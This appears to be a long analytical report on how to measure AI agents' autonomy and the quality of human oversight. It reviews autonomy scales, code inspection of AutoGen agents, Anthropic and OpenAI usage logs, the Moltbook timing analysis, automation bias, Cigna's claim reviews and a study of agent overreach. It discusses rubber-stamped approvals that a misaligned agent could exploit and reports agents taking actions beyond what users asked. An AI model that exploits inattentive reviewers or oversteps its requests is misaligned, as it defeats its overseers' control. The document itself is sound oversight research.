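| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but doesn't change how the work happens or who does it |
| AL2 | Assists | AI meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person still makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
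| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Each level combines human involvement in setting direction, execution and review, which usually decline together but don't have to. If an AI writes an entire program from a one-line request and a programmer then checks every line, the execution looks like AL4 and the review looks like AL2. AL5 also allows "little" human involvement, so people may still play some part in a task at that level.

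The ratings are the opinions of Epoch AI's researchers, who call them "quite subjective" and invite others to find better methods. The scale nevertheless soon appeared in company reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, and the company has published the shares of its work that fall at particular levels.

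### Reading the level from the code

Cihon and colleagues inspect an agent's orchestration code, the software that passes information between the language model, its tools and its user, so their method relies on neither opinion nor live testing. They tried it on applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for AI agents.

Their scheme has two parts: impact, which covers what the agent can do and where, and oversight, which covers how its steps fit together, whether it consults a person and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Raters look for particular settings in the code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent on "always" seeks input after every step, while one on "never" doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. If a group of agents has no limit on its rounds of conversation, raters score its orchestration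 as highly autonomous.

Three researchers scored ten applications, five of the most popular and five others they considered significant. The table gives the number of applications at each level after the researchers reached a consensus.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only: 0 | Preset tools: 2 | Can run any code: 8 |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory or computing power: 1 | Isolated from the host machine: 2 | Access to the internet and the host machine: 7 |
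| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence: 2 | Flexible, with a limit: 5 | No limit: 3 |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user: 2 | Consults the user about when to stop: 1 | Never consults the user: 7 |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users: 5 | Logs: 5 | No logs: 0 |

Only the row on consulting the user directly concerns human involvement. The ability to run code increases the effects an agent can have but doesn't reduce how much it is supervised. Logs allow someone to review what the agent did, but their existence doesn't show that anyone reviews them. Someone who wants to know how many people are involved in an agent's work should therefore read the rows separately.

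The method takes few resources, can't set off a harmful action, and could in principle cover thousands of open-source projects. It also showed that most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so an agent's configured autonomy may reflect a choice by the framework's designers that the operator never considered. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default that isolates code from the host machine.

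Inspecting an agent's code can't reveal how the agent behaves with real users and real data. Cihon and colleagues list adaptive behaviour, reliance on outside services and feedback from the environment among the things that inspection misses. Even the "always" setting, which sounds safest, is ambiguous, because an agent can carry on after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply. The code may therefore appear to require constant consultation while the agent runs unattended. Several of the ten applications are platforms on which other people build agents, so their scores don't describe any one operation. For a proprietary product, outsiders would first need the operator to share the code.

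### One operation at several levels

Like the "in the loop" labels, a level fits a type of action better than a whole operation. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Andon Market's agent Luna is roughly at level 5 for greeting cards and was closer to level 4 for the dismissal that made the news. The staff's prompting about the worker's lateness doesn't fit level 4, because Luna hadn't asked for help, or level 5, because an observer can't offer any. The nearest match is level 3, where users can comment and request changes. A certificate stating the highest applicable level would put the shop at 5 and leave out the dismissal.

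The same spread appears in technical work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how a Chinese team built a small language model with AI agents involved at every stage. Nine core contributors rated the agents as more independent in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgment.

Reporting the share of tasks at each level is better than giving one number, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that it can still hide a lot. Suppose a laboratory has five lines of research with 20 tasks each, and AI leads 40 of the 100 tasks. If AI leads eight tasks in every line, people remain closely involved throughout. If it leads all 20 in one line and five in each of the others, AI runs one line of research from start to finish. The reported share is 40% in both cases. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies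 report levels for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

### Blurred boundaries and disagreeing raters

The same level number means different things on different scales. At level 4 of J3016, the scale for automated driving, the system handles its own failures. At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the agent turns to its user when it fails, which is closer to J3016's level 3. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 4, the computer only suggests an action.

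The scales also differ in how they rate individual systems. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI for scientific research, has its own scale from L0 to L4. It gives both SWE-agent, which writes software, and The AI Scientist, which automates research projects, as examples of L2. Feng and colleagues list SWE-agent under level 4 and The AI Scientist under level 5, the top of their scale. The ratings differ because L2 depends on who verifies and accepts the results, while Feng and colleagues consider what the user does as the agent works. A scientist who only reads the finished paper and decides whether to publish it therefore counts as involved on the first scale, but hardly at all on the second.

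Raters can disagree even when they use the same scale. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.64, which they call substantial agreement. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for the human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

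The low kappa for actions may overstate how much the raters disagreed. Kappa falls when most cases belong in one category, because chance agreement is then high. For actions, eight of the ten applications were placed in the top category. If the individual ratings had roughly the same spread as the consensus, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that two raters agreed about 78% of the time, compared with about 84% for the human in the loop.

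Two of the consensus scores also seem to conflict with the coding rules. Cihon and colleagues say that in both Dream Team and a tool based on GraphRAG, one component requires a person and the components that execute the work do not. Their rules place such a mixture in the middle category, but their table lists Dream Team as never consulting the user and the GraphRAG tool as always doing so. They acknowledge a related difficulty in deciding whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

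### Approval on paper

All of these scales assume that the person performs the role described at each level. If the user of a level 4 agent approves everything unread, the agent works much as it would at level 5. Likewise, if the approver doesn't look at what they're approving, an AL4 task becomes hard to distinguish from AL5, and Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 becomes something like level 7, in which the computer acts and then informs the person.

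For level 4, Feng and colleagues leave open how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and whether a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive user to gain more freedom. Code inspection can't detect rubber stamping because the approval step is in the code. An assisted evaluation could easily miss it too, since a standby user who knows they are being tested will probably pay more attention than a clerk during ordinary work.

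The two levels still differ, because an inattentive approver can refuse a request that looks alarming, while an observer would have to shut the agent down to stop it. The value of being able to refuse depends on how often the approver would do so when it mattered, which autonomy levels don't measure.

### Levels as a design vocabulary

Supporters can fairly reply that much of this criticism judges levels against a purpose they were never meant to serve. Feng and colleagues offer theirs mainly to help developers make deliberate choices. A developer choosing between levels 3 and 4 is deciding whether to build a way for users to give detailed advice or only to approve and reject. The developer can then use the label to tell colleagues and customers what was decided. Disagreement among outside raters matters much less for this purpose, because developers know what they intended. Epoch AI similarly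 hopes that its list of tasks will give researchers a common vocabulary, and J3016 has given carmakers and regulators one for years.

This is a good defence of levels as descriptions of a design. It is weaker when someone relies on the level as evidence, as an issuer of autonomy certificates or a government receiving automation levels from AI companies would. An outsider then needs to be able to reach the same level independently, and to know which scale the operator used, which activities the level covers and who assigned it. Feng and colleagues seem to accept this, since their certificates would require an outside body to test the agent before anyone relied on the developer's description.

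## What usage logs show about deployed agents

Usage logs record what happened when an agent ran, whereas an autonomy level describes how the system is meant to work or how someone thinks it works. The logs show when the agent started and stopped, which tools it called, what a person approved and where someone interrupted it. Engineers call this automatically recorded data telemetry, and it is the main evidence for observed autonomy. The companies that supply AI models hold most of it. One of the fullest public accounts is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

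### Whole sessions and isolated tool calls

One of the study's two sources is Claude Code. Because it is Anthropic's own product, the company can follow a whole session and see how long the agent worked, what the user approved and when the user interrupted. But it is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

The other source is the public API, through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude models. It covers thousands of customers in many lines of business. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and assessed each one separately, using the instructions and conversation that came with it. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

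The software recorded timings directly. A Claude model classified the records for anything that needed judgment, such as how complex a task was or whether a person was involved, because privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the data.

### How long the agent works before it stops

A turn in Claude Code starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. However, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

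The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also cites METR's estimate that a Claude model could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The company acknowledges that this comparison is weaker than it looks, because METR's figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs.

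Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy. Like a robot's neglect time, it depends on speed. One of Anthropic's models has a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast, which could shorten a ten-minute turn to four minutes without increasing the person's involvement. An agent that splits its work among several subagents also finishes sooner. Long turns can also involve people often, since a request for permission doesn't end a turn and a 45-minute turn could contain a dozen human approvals.

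A change in the mix of users can also change the published figure for the longest turns. Those turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled within about a month. If newcomers doubled the number of turns and none of theirs ran long, the turn that used to mark the 99.9th percentile would now mark the 99.95th. The published 99.9th percentile would then fall even though nobody had given the agent less freedom.

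### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

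People may approve less and interrupt more because the two are alternative ways of correcting an agent. Suppose the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A new user sees the approval request and refuses it, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched off approval requests sees the edit happening and presses stop. Both users have made one correction, but counting approvals alone would miss the experienced user's.

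Anthropic concludes that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, and argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The conclusion about monitoring is plausible, but the logs are also consistent with other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however closely anyone watches. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication had averaged about five a day. Some of the apparent change with experience could reflect the habits of people who use the tool that heavily.

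Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, users stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

The larger gap is in the turns that nobody interrupts, which are about 91% of turns even for experienced users. Logs don't show whether the user watched every step of these turns or was away. Surveys can help a little. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, 57% reported that they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. The true share is probably below 57%, because people tend to overstate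 their own diligence.

### Human involvement in single tool calls

According to the classifications of API traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who grant agents more independence, may bring more of the complex work.

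Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

The 73% could be too high or too low. Staff checks found that the classifier was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates a forum handles messages written by people who aren't directing it. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound, but that holds only for the data available to the classifier. The true figure could be higher if a customer's employees read the agent's work before it goes out, or if the customer uses human workers it never mentions, because neither would appear in the API data.

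Even if the 73% figure is correct, it doesn't follow that 27% of calls went unreviewed, because a person can count as "in the loop" for having typed the original request without reviewing the call itself.

Sampling by call also gives long jobs more weight. Suppose an operation handles 90 jobs of two calls each, all with a person involved, and 10 jobs of 82 calls each, with nobody involved. People take part in 90% of the jobs but only 18% of the calls. The published percentages therefore describe the volume of agent activity, not the typical deployment.

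Some of the logged activity may not be real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades its models ordered ever took place, and it suspects that many of the most alarming tool calls, such as apparent data theft, were security tests. One company's traffic over a few months also can't show how people use agents built on other models.

### Who made the decisions

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), tried to measure something closer to control in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

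This split is more informative than a single autonomy score because it separates setting the direction from doing the work. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when the user kept control of execution and 16 when Claude controlled the planning. The percentages still depend on which decisions the classifier listed, and sessions are often too long and complex for people to label reliably as a check on its results.

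Later figures from Anthropic, reported in August 2026, fit the same pattern. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. People seem to have most of their influence early, when the agent proposes a plan. An auditor who counted only approvals of individual actions would find hundreds of near-automatic clicks and miss the discussion of the plan, which changed the course of the work.

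### When software takes over the approvals

The approval figures from February are already hard to compare with newer ones. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Among active users of the command-line version, 5% had written a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much. Many users who had never chosen full automatic approval had therefore come close to it by adding exceptions one at a time.

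The switch to auto mode in August would then have raised the share of sessions that run without manual approval even if no user had become more trusting. A plot of automatic approval over time should mark that date and separate sessions in which a classifier checked the actions from those in which nothing did.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 took place in a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can act without asking. The other 720 would previously have gone to the user, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead and approved 713. Of the seven it refused, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases, and the other three went to a person.

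Human approvals fell from 720 to three, though the ratio will vary with the work and the settings. Even under the old arrangement, 92.8% of the actions needed no human approval because the sandbox boundary already allowed them. The number of approvals in a log therefore depends heavily on where an engineer set that boundary.

OpenAI has also published larger-scale usage data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated from the text of each request how long the task would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. This share measures how much work people hand over, which can grow whether or not they check the results.

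In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time. Inside the company, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point, and the heaviest users logged about 71 hours of agent time in a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. Nobody can watch that much activity as it happens, so the number of overlapping sessions may be a better measure of human attention than the length of any one turn.

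Johnston and colleagues include gaps of up to 30 minutes in an agent's runtime and discard longer gaps, which they attribute mostly to agents waiting for the user. A 20-minute wait for somebody to answer could therefore count as 20 minutes of agent work.

Both companies' main figures also leave out the cases where people are likely to be least involved, such as agents started by a timer. The Claude Code analyses cover only interactive sessions, though Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. The Codex runtimes exclude turns that ran as part of a batch script.

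### An independent set of logs

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who installed a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the comparison with Anthropic's figures uses only that part.

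| Measure | Anthropic's logs | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent stops to ask for clarification | More than the user interrupts | About 3%, fewer than the user interrupts |

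In both sets of logs, most turns are very short and a few are very long. The two sets differ on who starts the conversation when something is unclear. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It presented these questions as a form of oversight that the agent provides. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse and called the low rate of questions surprising. The difference could come from the tasks, the users, the period or the definition of a question. For now, the claim that agents reliably stop when they are unsure rests on one company's data.

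The independent logs also show involvement that a count of approvals and interruptions would leave out. After about 46% of prompts, users responded to the agent's finished work by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure, which is roughly ten times the rate of interruptions. They did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the final code, so an agent can do nearly all of the execution while a person repeatedly corrects or rejects its work. Users also deleted about 30% of agent-written code before saving a final version.

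*AgentLogs* (2026), which describes a newer collection of agent logs from the code-hosting site GitHub, points out that SWE-chat covers only developers who install the recording tool and save its output, which favours sessions that went well. If people tend not to save the sessions they abandon in frustration, the true rate of pushback is probably higher than the recorded rate.

Other public logs provide less information. *TraceLab* (2026) contains records from both Claude and Codex agents and reports about eight steps and 11 tool calls per request, close to Anthropic's average of ten actions. The published version omits user messages and tool outputs to protect privacy, so researchers can count the steps but can't tell whether a user's second message corrected the agent or thanked it.

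### What developers report about deployed systems

Coding assistants are a special case because a programmer is usually present while they work. The best evidence on other kinds of agent is a survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which collected 306 valid responses from people who build agents and included interviews with 20 teams. Its main results come from the 86 responses that described systems in production or in a pilot phase, in fields that included finance, technology and corporate services.

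The figure cited earlier, that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, comes from this survey, which also found that 47% run fewer than five. Every question was optional, and only 60 respondents answered this one, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. A random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through conferences, an online course and their professional networks.

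According to the interviews, the numbers are low because teams deliberately constrain their agents. Sixteen of the 20 teams had built their agents around a structured workflow. One system that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent completes each part alone but can't change the order or the goal. In another system, the agent recommends a fix for a technical fault and an engineer carries it out. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it confined the agent to a sandbox. Teams said they limited the number of steps because longer runs were less predictable.

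The step counts therefore describe configured autonomy as the developers remember it. They show how many steps a system can take before it needs a person, but not what that person does. The engineer in the second example might examine every recommendation or apply them all unread. "Intervention" may also cover different kinds of events. More than 90% of the deployed agents served human users, so for some agents the intervention after four automatic steps may be a customer reading the answer.

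The survey closed in October 2025, before the coding tools began using classifiers for approvals. Pan and colleagues offer their results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates. They are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up.

### Inferring human involvement from posting times

Anyone without the operator's logs or cooperation has to rely on what is visible from outside. Lists of an agent's tools don't help much. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 publicly available tools, notes that autonomy depends on how a system is configured, not on which tools it can access. The timing of activity is more promising, because software and people are active at different times.

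The most ambitious attempt to measure human involvement concerns Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026 and restricted posting to AI agents. Within days, agents there were apparently debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. News coverage treated this as a sign of what agents do when left alone. Security researchers then found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and that people could post as any agent.

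Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from that of their owners. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes each one on a regular "heartbeat", set for Moltbook at four hours or more. On waking, an agent reads the site and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while an owner who told it to post would do so at odd moments. For each author with at least five posts, he calculated the coefficient of variation:

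Coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. A score of 1 means the intervals between an agent's posts typically differ from their average by as much as the average itself. Li's data cover 226,938 posts over 14 days.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share of classified authors | Share of all authors |
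|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Not calculated | Fewer than five posts | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The main result, that people influenced 54.8% of active agents, applies to fewer than one in ten authors on the site. The method also seems likely to misclassify many of the authors it covers.

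One problem is that agents don't have to post every time they wake. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its heartbeats, the expected coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts is √(1 − p), which falls below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts on a quarter of its heartbeats scores about 0.87 and counts as ambiguous, even though no person has intervened.

The site's shutdown causes a bigger distortion. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and it returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour gap, but the times he gives are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, five times before the shutdown and five times after it, would have eight intervals of four hours and one of about 68. The average would be 11.1 hours and the standard deviation about 20, giving a score of 1.8, which would put a perfectly regular agent well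 inside the human-influenced group. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. The uncorrected gap may partly explain why the autonomous share was 47.9% in the days just after the restart and 39.3% later, but only 15.3% for the whole period.

The opposite error could also occur if an owner wrote every post personally and had a timer publish one every four hours, which would look autonomous. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate the schedule, but he thinks few would put up with the inconvenience.

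Li's main check on the method uses the site's restart. The site had cancelled every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li takes this to show that human-operated agents came back first. The check is weak because an attentive owner could reconnect an agent early without dictating its posts. For agents that had also posted before the shutdown, the scores would include the long gap, which would make their timing look irregular whoever was in charge. The 36.9% also doesn't match the 54.8% reported for the full data, and Li also writes elsewhere that the agents running on heartbeats returned before the human operators did.

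Li then traced six of the site's most famous themes to the first account that mentioned each. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and he attributes four of the six to people. Three of those four, including the consciousness posts and Crustafarianism, came from accounts with irregular timing. The fourth, hostility to humans, came from an account with an ambiguous score of 0.88, but Li attributed it to people because such posts became about seven times rarer after the restart. These findings are a good reason not to cite the episode as evidence of independent machine behaviour. They don't establish that a person wrote any particular post, because the timing scores are subject to the same errors here.

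There is also no set of accounts whose real operators are known, so nobody can calculate how often the method is wrong. Li looked for support in promotional language and in the profiles of the agents' owners, but neither was significantly associated with timing. He interprets this as evidence that the three signals measure different aspects of human influence, but it could equally mean that one or more of them doesn't measure human influence at all. He suggests testing the method on agents that researchers themselves have prompted, which would at least provide an error rate.

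Timing was firmer evidence on a narrower question, whether several accounts had the same operator. Four accounts produced 32.4% of all comments in the first part of the study. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent owners would be very unlikely to produce that pattern so many times, so a single script probably controlled all four. This doesn't show that a person wrote the comments, because someone could have started the script and left it to run.

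## Testing whether a human reviewer changes the outcome

An approval in a log looks the same whether the person studied the proposal or clicked without reading it. To determine effective autonomy, an analyst needs to know what the reviewer would have done with a bad proposal.

### Automation bias

A reviewer who forms a judgment instead of rubber-stamping can still give it up too easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

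*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how an AI's advice changed medical experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts gave an estimate, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, they changed their answer on whether the figure was above or below 25% to match the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, so the reported rate of automation bias is about 7% (38 of 560). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the chance that an expert drops a correct answer when shown a wrong one must be higher. Time pressure didn't change the rate, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

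The experiment works because the first estimate records what the expert would have decided alone. An ordinary approval log has no such entry.

Following bad advice is an error of commission. People also make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, measured only errors of commission and found rates below 10% in both groups. Errors of omission may matter more when an agent refers only some of its actions to a person, because the approval log has no record of the other actions.

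### What approval records can suggest

The override rate is the fraction of reviewed AI proposals that the human changes or rejects. A low rate can result from a good system or an inattentive reviewer, as two hypothetical operations show.

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects | 20 | 20 |
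| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong proposals that go ahead | 0 | 180 |

Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's requests, which Anthropic read as a sign of habit. The rate could also come from careful review if 97% of the requests were sound. A high override rate is also inconclusive, because the reviewer may be rejecting good proposals.

The edit rate, the share of proposals that reviewers alter before approving, can also mislead because many edits are cosmetic. A reviewer who changes "Hi" to "Dear" in every email has a 100% edit rate but may never have checked the refund amount. The rate also depends on how much work an edit takes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions and randomly varied the task. When participants had to correct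 the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. An operator could therefore lower its edit rate by adding a box to a form where reviewers must enter corrections. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably.

Approval time is more informative when it is short than when it is long. If a proposal takes a minute to read, someone who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it, unless they saw it earlier. Someone who takes ten minutes may have been thinking carefully or may have been away from their desk. Averages hide this variation. For example, 99 approvals of one second each and one of five minutes average about four seconds. Heavy volume can also lead reviewers to rubber-stamp proposals, which Pistillo and colleagues warn is happening at leading AI companies.

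A reviewer needs enough information to spot a mistake. A clerk who sees only "Approve payment of $1,600?" has almost nothing to check, but could make a real decision if the screen also showed the supplier, the invoice and the usual price. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. For example, a finished report may look fine even if the agent deleted a file while writing it.

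Showing reviewers everything the agent did isn't enough either. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of its steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. Shorter reviews therefore aren't necessarily worse, and a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they checked well.

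### Cigna's claim reviews

The best-known dispute over approval times concerns the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents.

The denials went through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

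The documents also provide a check that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average. According to an internal scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had about 9.5 seconds for each claim, which is enough time to glance at the codes but not to read a medical record.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement on its website, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically and involves no algorithms or AI. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually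 and receives no more than 50 at a time.

If the decision only requires comparing two codes, a doctor may need just a moment to confirm it, but then the doctor also has little to add to what the software has done. The most useful missing figure is how often medical directors refused to approve a denial the software had proposed, which neither ProPublica's article nor Cigna's statement gives. Appeals are a poor substitute because Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

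ProPublica reported that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce later asked Cigna for documents, joining several state and federal regulators who were examining the practice. Patients also sued in California. In March 2025 the court dismissed their main claim, for benefits under their health plans, but let some patients continue with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition.

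In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

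In August 2026 the case was still at the evidence-gathering stage, and the court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by then. The two remaining named plaintiffs were due to ask the court in October to let them represent a wider class of patients, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027.

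### People supervising an agent

Experimenters can avoid this kind of dispute by deciding in advance which proposals a reviewer should reject. Yan (2026) did this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. Eleven were part of the assigned work, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

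Yan compared three ways of controlling the agent. One group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, and the system prompted them whenever an "ask" rule applied.

People who approved each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreach actions, or 40.3%. The AI reviewer let through about 46%, and the group with standing rules about 60%. The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically.

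The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved every action, but fewer interruptions didn't lead to more careful decisions. However, the groups differed in several other ways, and 18 prompts are probably too few to cause the fatigue of a full working day.

The results also show how an override rate can mislead. If the per-action approvers accepted all 11 legitimate actions, they rejected about 23% of all actions. An auditor might take that rate as a sign of vigilance, although the approvers let through two in five of the actions they should have stopped.

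Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, because an action can go beyond a request and still be welcome. The day was also simulated, so no one stood to lose real money or files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the field because most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. The 40.3% figure is good evidence that approval doesn't guarantee protection, but it isn't an estimate of how often a bank's staff would miss an error.

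### A measure of the reviewer's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that an analyst can calculate from records of what a system recommended and what then happened. It is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

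Human causal responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is the automation's output. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p of "yes", it is:

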